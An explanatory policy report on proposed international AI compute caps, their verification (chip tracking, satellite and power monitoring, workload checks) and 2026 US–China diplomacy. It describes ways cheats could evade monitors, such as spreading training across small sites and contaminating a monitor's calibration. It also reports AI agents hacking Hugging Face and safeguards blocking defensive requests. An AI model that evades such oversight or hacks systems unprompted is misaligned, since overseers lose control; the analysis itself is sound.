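This is a good argument for limiting research if governments want a cap to last for decades. A treaty meant to last two or three years could omit most of the research rules.

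Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. An earlier draft also suggested monitoring their whereabouts.

These methods are meant to catch human researchers, but AI now does some of the research too. The draft lets people keep running existing models, which someone could use to look for better training methods. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore need to be much stricter than their 2025 draft.

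### Would research limits violate free speech?

Scher and colleagues point to several American precedents for keeping research secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as somebody creates it, even somebody who has never worked for the government. The government can also order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. Until 1996 it treated some encryption software as a munition and restricted its export.

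These precedents are weaker than they look. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this kind of secrecy is constitutional. In a 2000 case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

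Nuclear weapons research was also mostly secret from the start, whereas AI researchers have published openly for decades. A government could more easily defend a ban on publishing one method that sharply cut training costs than a ban covering much of a field. Voluntary restraint would avoid the legal problem. Biologists set a precedent at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But a few determined researchers could undo a voluntary halt in AI.

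### Disputes and withdrawal

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then call a challenge inspection, and the government would have to open the suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours. These steps could take six days, which is fast for diplomacy but more than half the time Colossus 2 would need to match Grok 4's training compute.

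A bigger weakness is that every council member would have to agree to the inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but those go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop them. The same rule would make an AI treaty stronger, although both countries might then refuse to sign. Even with that rule, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

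If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, take away some of the offender's chips or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", a category that includes force.

A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, which North Korea left in 2003. During that time it would have to hand over or disable all its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If the United States left, it would have to give up every large AI site in the country, including New Carlisle and Colossus 2. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply, and the other members would have to decide whether to stop it.

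Scher and colleagues mention some ways to make leaving the treaty harder. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, similar to the joint off-switch Hendrycks and colleagues suggested for MAIM. Members could make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner's government withdrew.

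### Enforcement by force

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them most other modern processors. A non-member could still rent AI chips in a member country, where inspectors would monitor how it used them. If a country pursued a prohibited project anyway, members would try diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project.

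Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that, as a last step, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," even in a country outside the agreement. He argued that they should fear a war less than a violation of the halt, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent a violation. Many readers were appalled. He was writing about governments enforcing a treaty, and he has opposed violence by individuals.

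Yudkowsky believes that building superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. If he is right, a limited war would be a smaller disaster, even for the country under attack. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% would find a serious risk of nuclear war much harder to justify.

The draft treaty is more cautious about the use of force. Scher and colleagues want force to be used only to prevent superintelligence and to end once the threat is gone. Other members would agree not to obstruct a reasonable attack, but they would review it afterwards and could complain if a government had abused the power. A country that had left the treaty could still be attacked if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

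This brings back the danger of preventive attack that a treaty is supposed to reduce, and even part of MAIM. Scher and colleagues favor gathering chips in fewer places partly because that would make them "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence", which they expect to discourage cheating.

A treaty would remove some of the causes of a mistaken attack. Governments would have agreed on the limits in advance, and inspectors at declared sites could supply much better evidence than spies. The United States and China would also work together against most violators, so a dispute with a third country would be less likely to become a war between the two.

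But one clause in the draft would make mistakes more likely. Under it, members would assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. That assumption would apply even to a company that secretly trained an oversized medical model, though bombing the company would be absurd. Negotiators could reduce this danger by reserving force for much larger violations.

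Threats of force would also be most credible against the countries least able to build superintelligence. If Russia refused to join and built a large cluster, the members would be threatening a state with thousands of nuclear warheads. If China or the United States broke the treaty, the other would face much the same choice as under MAIM, and would have less time to decide if the violator used a large existing site.

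The treaty also wouldn't settle whether members could legally attack a non-member. A treaty can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't signed it, so an attack would still have to comply with the UN Charter. Russia could veto any approval by the Security Council.

### Would a moratorium be toothless without force?

Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary moratorium. They argued that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty nobody could verify would be ineffective. They expected states to break any such treaty unless it was backed by a threat of force.

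This is a fair criticism of a bare promise to stop, but the MIRI draft provides for both inspections and force. Both camps want inspections backed by the threat of sabotage or attack, and they disagree mainly about what to forbid. MAIM would let companies train ever larger models as long as people directed the research, whereas the MIRI draft would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The point about armed forces is harder to answer. A general who expects a better model to win the next war will resist a cap, and inspections wouldn't change that. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would accept a halt if they understood the risk of extinction. They may be right, but the treaty would then depend on persuading leaders whose own defence officials have been telling them the opposite.

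### What would a halt cost?

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting companies and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field, and that governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks.

A rough calculation shows how much the case for a halt depends on the size of the extinction risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a ten-year halt delayed medical advances that would have prevented 5% of those deaths. Then 30 million more people would die. Suppose also that the halt cut the risk of extinction in half. If that risk was 10%, the halt would save an expected 400 million of the 8 billion people alive today. If the risk was 0.1%, it would save only 4 million. The expected number of lives saved would equal the number lost at a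 risk of about 0.75%.

The level of risk that would justify a halt is much lower for someone who cares about future generations, and higher for someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a few years. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave lower figures, though these could still have been well above 0.75%.

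The calculation also assumes that the halt would reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce it substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a longer one in case safety research proves hard. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had spent years successfully solving AI control problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. If the halt ended before then, governments would have made many of the sacrifices it required and might still face most of the danger.

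### Who would control the controllers?

Officials could abuse the power to locate every large group of AI chips, approve training runs and track researchers, for example by protecting favoured companies or watching political opponents. Scher and colleagues concede this risk and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

Treaty supporters mainly reply that the race is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with hardly any public oversight. This is a strong argument against leaving the companies alone. It is a weaker argument against having each country regulate its own developers through courts and elected legislatures, which could also restrain the companies without giving Washington and Beijing control over everyone else's chips.

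Shared control would also be a weak safeguard as long as the council had only two members. The United States and China could agree to exempt projects they both liked while holding everyone else to the cap. Adding members such as India, France or Japan would make that harder, but each new member could also block an inspection, because the council decides by consensus.

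## Could compliance with a compute treaty be checked?

A government that gave up large training runs would want evidence that its rivals had too. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips, look for undeclared data centres, check what the declared chips were doing and detect forbidden research. They could start counting chips almost at once, and satellites can already pick out large sites. Methods for checking what a data centre is computing without seeing its owner's secrets are still prototypes. Small hidden sites and small research projects would be the hardest to find.

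### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 study for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings. Their main reasons are that developers may learn to make many small data centres work as one and that very few companies make the chips.

Once countries had declared their chips, inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and put up cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Inspectors could do this with existing technology and would need only permission to enter.

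Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could already follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, as the MIRI draft requires. They doubt that anybody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips in the next few years.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They think further work would identify many of the other owners but still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Finding where a chip is located is also harder than finding who owns it. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites.

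Sales records are least reliable when buyers hide their purchases, which is when inspectors would need them most. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC. In September 2026, C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

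Chips could also report roughly where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

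Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Its main weakness is the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. Someone who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to impersonate a chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. In small tests, they recognised the same chip up to 100% of the time.

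*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours timed signals backed up by physical inspections. It assessed the signals as a way to enforce American export controls, and concluded that they would produce useful leads at a feasible cost but have significant shortcomings. Under a treaty, too, the signals would mostly help inspectors decide where to go, because a chip that stops responding might be broken, unplugged or stolen, and somebody would have to visit to find out.

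### Finding undeclared sites

The cooling equipment that makes large data centres visible to satellites shrinks with the site. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually, because the building is small for such equipment |
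| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those at a hospital or hotel | Rarely |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No |

They rely largely on one test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used software to search satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies can probably do better.

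Electricity records could help inspectors find data centres, because a data centre draws about the same power day and night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But there were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use that much power. Cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and some draw hundreds of megawatts, so a government might hide AI chips in one.

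All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a secret government site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

The best evidence might then come from people, since a site that large needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom could report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most in countries where informers face prison or worse.

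### Checking what declared chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong writer who disclaims any expertise, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Better verification tools would allow them to reopen.

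*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors could make a secret training run extremely difficult if they worked alongside a developer's staff, questioned them and examined the hardware and digital records. This is plausible for a commercial laboratory whose employees can resign and talk to journalists, but less so for a military site where the government has picked the staff and might not let foreigners in at all.

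Most of the technical proposals are ways to check the owner's records without reading the secrets in them. Scher and Thiergart call the basic method compute accounting, and it would work roughly like this:

1. The owner logs every job, with the number of chips it used and for how long.
2. For each job, the owner gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the code and data. Inspectors can't work out the code and data from the string, but it will no longer match if the owner alters either.
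3. Inspectors pick some jobs at random. The owner sends the real code and data to a secure computer, which checks them against the commitment and runs part of the job again.
4. Inspectors add up the hours in the log. If the honest jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were available, too little is left for a large training run.

Inspectors wouldn't have to rerun many of the logged jobs. If 1% of them were false, rerunning 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false job. The difficulty is what Scher and Thiergart call the "tall order" of finding a computer for the reruns that both governments trust with their secrets.

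The commitments also have to match what the chips actually did. Some recent chips support confidential computing, which can prove what code they are running while hiding the data from outsiders. Another possibility is to record the traffic on a data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips, generating 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. Off-the-shelf equipment can record a fingerprint of that much traffic, and engineers could quickly test the idea on a single rack.

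Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. An equal share of those 40 gigabytes would give each group about 50 megabytes a second, plenty for sending text to customers. In ordinary training, though, the groups would have to exchange updates to the whole model, typically at least once a minute. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange would take about 11 hours. Scher and Thiergart think limiting connections this way needs only minor changes to existing technology. It would work less well against training methods that compress the updates or exchange them rarely.

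A chip's electricity use can also reveal whether it is training a model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a program to recordings of permitted work (running a model or sitting idle) so that it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a further test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

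This method seems harder to fool than programs that learn from examples of cheating. Kimpson describes two other tests from 2026 in which such programs identified workloads with 97% and 98% accuracy. But one of them caught only 43% of the training when it was disguised in a way the program had not learned.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated ones, since a large training run would set off thousands of alarms together. A more serious weakness is that the owner could run some training while inspectors were recording permitted work to set the alarm level. Mixing 18 stretches of training into the 340 that Kimpson used for this made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that it had failed. Kimpson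 tested only one chip and one small model, and didn't test the monitor against an owner who kept adjusting the disguise to beat it.

Cryptographers are working on proofs that don't require sensors. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a developer commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would show that the developer hadn't secretly swapped in a new model, but not what its other chips were doing.

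Such proofs suit a complete pause on training, when chips may run only approved models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on them alone. A treaty that allows training below a cap also has to measure the permitted runs, which is probably harder. The MIRI draft would need both kinds of check because it lets developers train medium-sized models.

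How accurate the checks have to be depends on the treaty. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log and disclose how much of their compute goes into making AI more capable. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check an agreement to cut such research from two-thirds of a company's compute to a fifth. But the error would be too large for the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 6% of Colossus 2 is about 67,000 H100s, which could reach the cap in about eight hours.

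### Detecting forbidden research

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on some AI research. Many are ordinary police and intelligence work, such as search warrants and sting operations. The auditors proposed in the MIRI draft could work in laboratories full time, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power station since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance, and inspectors could test new models for unexplained improvements. An AI inspector, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggested for MAIM, could read all of a laboratory's code.

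A small secret project would be much harder to find. Scher cites a study of the improved methods behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods came from work that used fewer than eight H100s, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

Inspectors might still catch the later stages of research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Most people would also obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

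AI could undo that reduction. If a ban stopped 90% of the research but AI made the remaining researchers ten times as productive, progress would continue at the same speed. AI systems that do research are also easier to copy and hide than human researchers. They would make enforcement easier in one way, because reading everything an AI writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than spying on scientists.

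### How long would the tools take to build?

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made the most detailed assessment in July 2025. Their study, led from Oxford University, deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
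- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover that secret work too.

Even so, they concluded that states could not yet verify rules for AI in data centres in 2025, but could within a few years. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armed forces would not want foreigners to examine them.

Harack and colleagues' optimism depends on putting the new hardware outside the AI chips. Redesigning the chips would take years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Separate devices, such as monitors for network cables, can be much simpler, and older factories could make them while both governments watch. Harack's team thinks engineers might need only several months of focused work to design, build and install the devices.

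Both governments would also have to inspect and then continuously monitor the hardware at every relevant site, protect it against the best hackers in the world, and jointly build a neutral data centre to run the checks. Harack and colleagues say that without the political will to do this, most AI computing will remain impossible to verify. They add that the cost and difficulty of monitoring networks on this scale are unknown.

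Estimates of how long the technology for these checks would take to develop vary widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for checks built into hardware that run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board also doubts that today's confidential computing could keep out every government. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of development, but that inspectors could often make up for missing technology with more physical access. They were hopeful about a secure processor, attached to existing chips, that could compare a chip's memory with the job its owner had declared. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

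These findings aren't independent of one another. Scher also contributed to the Oxford study, and the UN board consulted Scher, Harack and Trager. More recently, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, says that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements.

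Work on verification has sped up since the Oxford study, but the field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May of more than 100 researchers and engineers. In August, Perrigo (2026) still wrote of "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a verification system that takes "a few years" to build could arrive too late.

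### Better evidence exposes more secrets

Governments could have good tools for checking compliance and still disagree about how much checking was enough. In 1963, the United States wanted seven test-ban inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both were also thinking about espionage, because inspectors looking for a bomb test could see other things.

The technical and political problems affected each other. Suppose instruments detected 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union and one was a secret test. Seven inspections at randomly chosen tremor sites would have a 14% chance of finding it, and three would have a 6% chance. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 70% and 30%. Three inspections would then be more likely to find the test than seven had been before, and would reveal fewer secrets.

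Better sensors could reduce the number of data centres that inspectors had to enter, but the sensors may reveal secrets themselves. Daley argues that in AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. Detailed records of chip use would make cheating harder, but a rival could analyse them with AI and learn things that the treaty never required anyone to disclose. Less detailed records would leave more uncertainty, which politicians who opposed the treaty could use to demand more inspections.

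The neutral data centre is meant to avoid this problem by taking in secret data and releasing only a verdict. Each government would still have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with the building. Daley's more modest proposal, in which countries only declare large training runs, would need less proof. A jointly run office would compare the owners' records with the chip registry and ask to visit only when the two didn't match.

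### How many hidden chips would a cheat need?

At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations a year. Dividing the size of a training run by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in a year. The table gives this number for the highest and lowest caps in the draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one cap in between, and a run the size of Grok 4's. The power estimates are based on about a kilowatt per chip, including cooling. The last column shows how many chips would be needed to train an equally capable model three years from now, if better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds a year.

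| Training run | Chips needed now | Power now | Chips needed in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (lowest cap) | 63 | 0.06 megawatts | 3 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 630 | 0.6 megawatts | 24 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | 1,200 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (highest caps) | 63,000 | 63 megawatts | 2,300 |

A cheat with more patience would need fewer chips. Training a model of Grok 4's size over two years would take 16,000.

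Satellites couldn't detect 63 chips, so inspectors couldn't reliably enforce the lowest cap. But one more model of that size would do little harm, because such models are already common. A low cap also leaves a safety margin, since anyone building a model far beyond today's would have to exceed the cap by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and would need a site that satellites have a good chance of detecting. By contrast, anyone who exceeded a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would already have one of the most powerful models in the world.

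### What would weaken verification?

Better algorithms weaken verification the most because they reduce the compute that a hidden project needs. In three years, a hidden copy of today's Grok 4 project would need about 1,200 chips and 1.2 megawatts, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the necessary compute falls. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but remains possible.

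A cheat could avoid the three-year wait by spreading training over several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each could together match Grok 4's training compute in a year. Each would draw about 3 megawatts, well below the size at which Clymer's software succeeded. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. But ten sites need more staff who can keep a secret, and slower connections between them would probably delay the training.

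Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer about each problem or having many copies check one another's answers. None of this counts toward a cap on training, and sensors would correctly show that the chips were only running a permitted model. To stop permitted models from doing forbidden research, inspectors might have to monitor what people ask them, which would be far more intrusive than measuring electricity.

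Consumer hardware is another gap. Harack and colleagues note that the best graphics cards for video games are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A treaty could register the most powerful cards or require manufacturers to limit what they can do. Leaving them out would be much simpler and probably safe at first, because it is difficult to connect tens of thousands of gaming cards well enough to train a frontier model. Leaving them out would become less safe as the number of cards needed fell.

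Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may be unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 30 training runs of Grok 4's size in a year, though the chips presumably belong to many different owners. If inspectors controlled the factories, nobody could replace the hidden chips as they broke down. But if 10% failed every year, nearly three-quarters would still work after three years. By then, each could do as much towards training a model of a given ability as 27 such chips can today, so the smaller hidden stock would be about 20 times as useful for that purpose as it is now.

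## How far have governments moved toward limits?

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the compute anyone may use for AI, and no government has agreed to let foreign inspectors count its chips. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, and six American companies have promised President Trump that they will have their safety controls audited. Only domestic laws restrict or record compute.

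| Measure | Status | Limits compute? | Counts it? | Inspects it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | Law | Yes, for China and some other countries | Licensed sales only | Occasional checks on buyers |
| European Union's AI Act | Law | No | Developers report the largest models | No |
| AI company leaders' call for a slower pace | Public statement | No | No | No |
| White House accord with six AI companies | Voluntary | No | No | No, auditors check safety controls |
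| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September | No | No | No |
| Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen | Spoken understandings | No | No | No |
| Britain's Manchester Compact on human control of AI | Proposal for 2027 | No | No | Perhaps, through independent checks |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must then assess and reduce the model's risks, but the act does not limit its size. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as the location and computing power of their largest clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

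The Trump administration also dropped a limit on chip sales abroad. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have let most countries buy only about 50,000 H100s each over three years, unless they made special arrangements. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

### AI companies ask for a slower pace

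In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most capable models. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, gives three reasons for the change. AI agents had hacked the open-model host Hugging Face, people had tried to use Claude for bioweapons research, and the public was increasingly anxious. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI down, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

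The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to "new commitments" by chief executives. Their statement has no legal force and gives no government the right to inspect their chips.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman took proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Amodei's plan, which starts with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If that is true, the companies have more freedom to slow down than they often claim.

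AI companies' investors may be harder to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who buy shares at those prices presumably expect the companies to use much more compute.

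Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a smaller company, thinks the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI. He told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, his team tried to use closed American models for its defence, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. The testing and verification that Altman and Amodei want would be easiest for large companies to afford.

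### Does the White House accord bind anyone?

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI of every kind. He ordered federal agencies to start using the term the same day.

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

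1. The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure it doesn't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

An auditor would have no reason to object to a company training a model ten times larger than its last one, as long as the controls were working. The auditor would report to the company's own board, so a foreign government would learn nothing. Still, people who gain experience auditing these companies might be useful to a later treaty.

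The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a firm that openly broke its promises could conceivably face a case, but the president appoints the commissioners. The text does say that laws may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

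Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. At the same event, held on the day the government signed its main agreement on AI safety, he repeated his support for building data centres quickly, which would increase the supply of compute.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The signs before their September summit in Washington were mixed. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

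US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' wordings, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. AI is seventh of the eight items in the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

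Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. It could still be valuable. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company without orders, Beijing could say so before Washington treated the intrusion as an attack.

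The channel covers only incidents, so the two governments would have to negotiate again to get the advance declarations of large training runs that Daley proposes.

Some people have compared the channel to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline did not limit any weapons, and the superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until nine years later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit also brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

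### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi hadn't discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

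Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is much broader than the 2024 Biden-Xi understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

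In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi says China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a term the report uses only for his remarks. The report mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

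These accounts are compatible but describe different commitments. "Human control" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that somebody can switch the system off. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Even the strictest version would let both countries train models of any size.

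Three days before the meeting, the United States unilaterally announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. This was the only decision about compute that week.

### Proposals from Britain and Singapore

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which makes it a better forum than a meeting of allies. But it works by consensus, so any of the three could remove anything it disliked.

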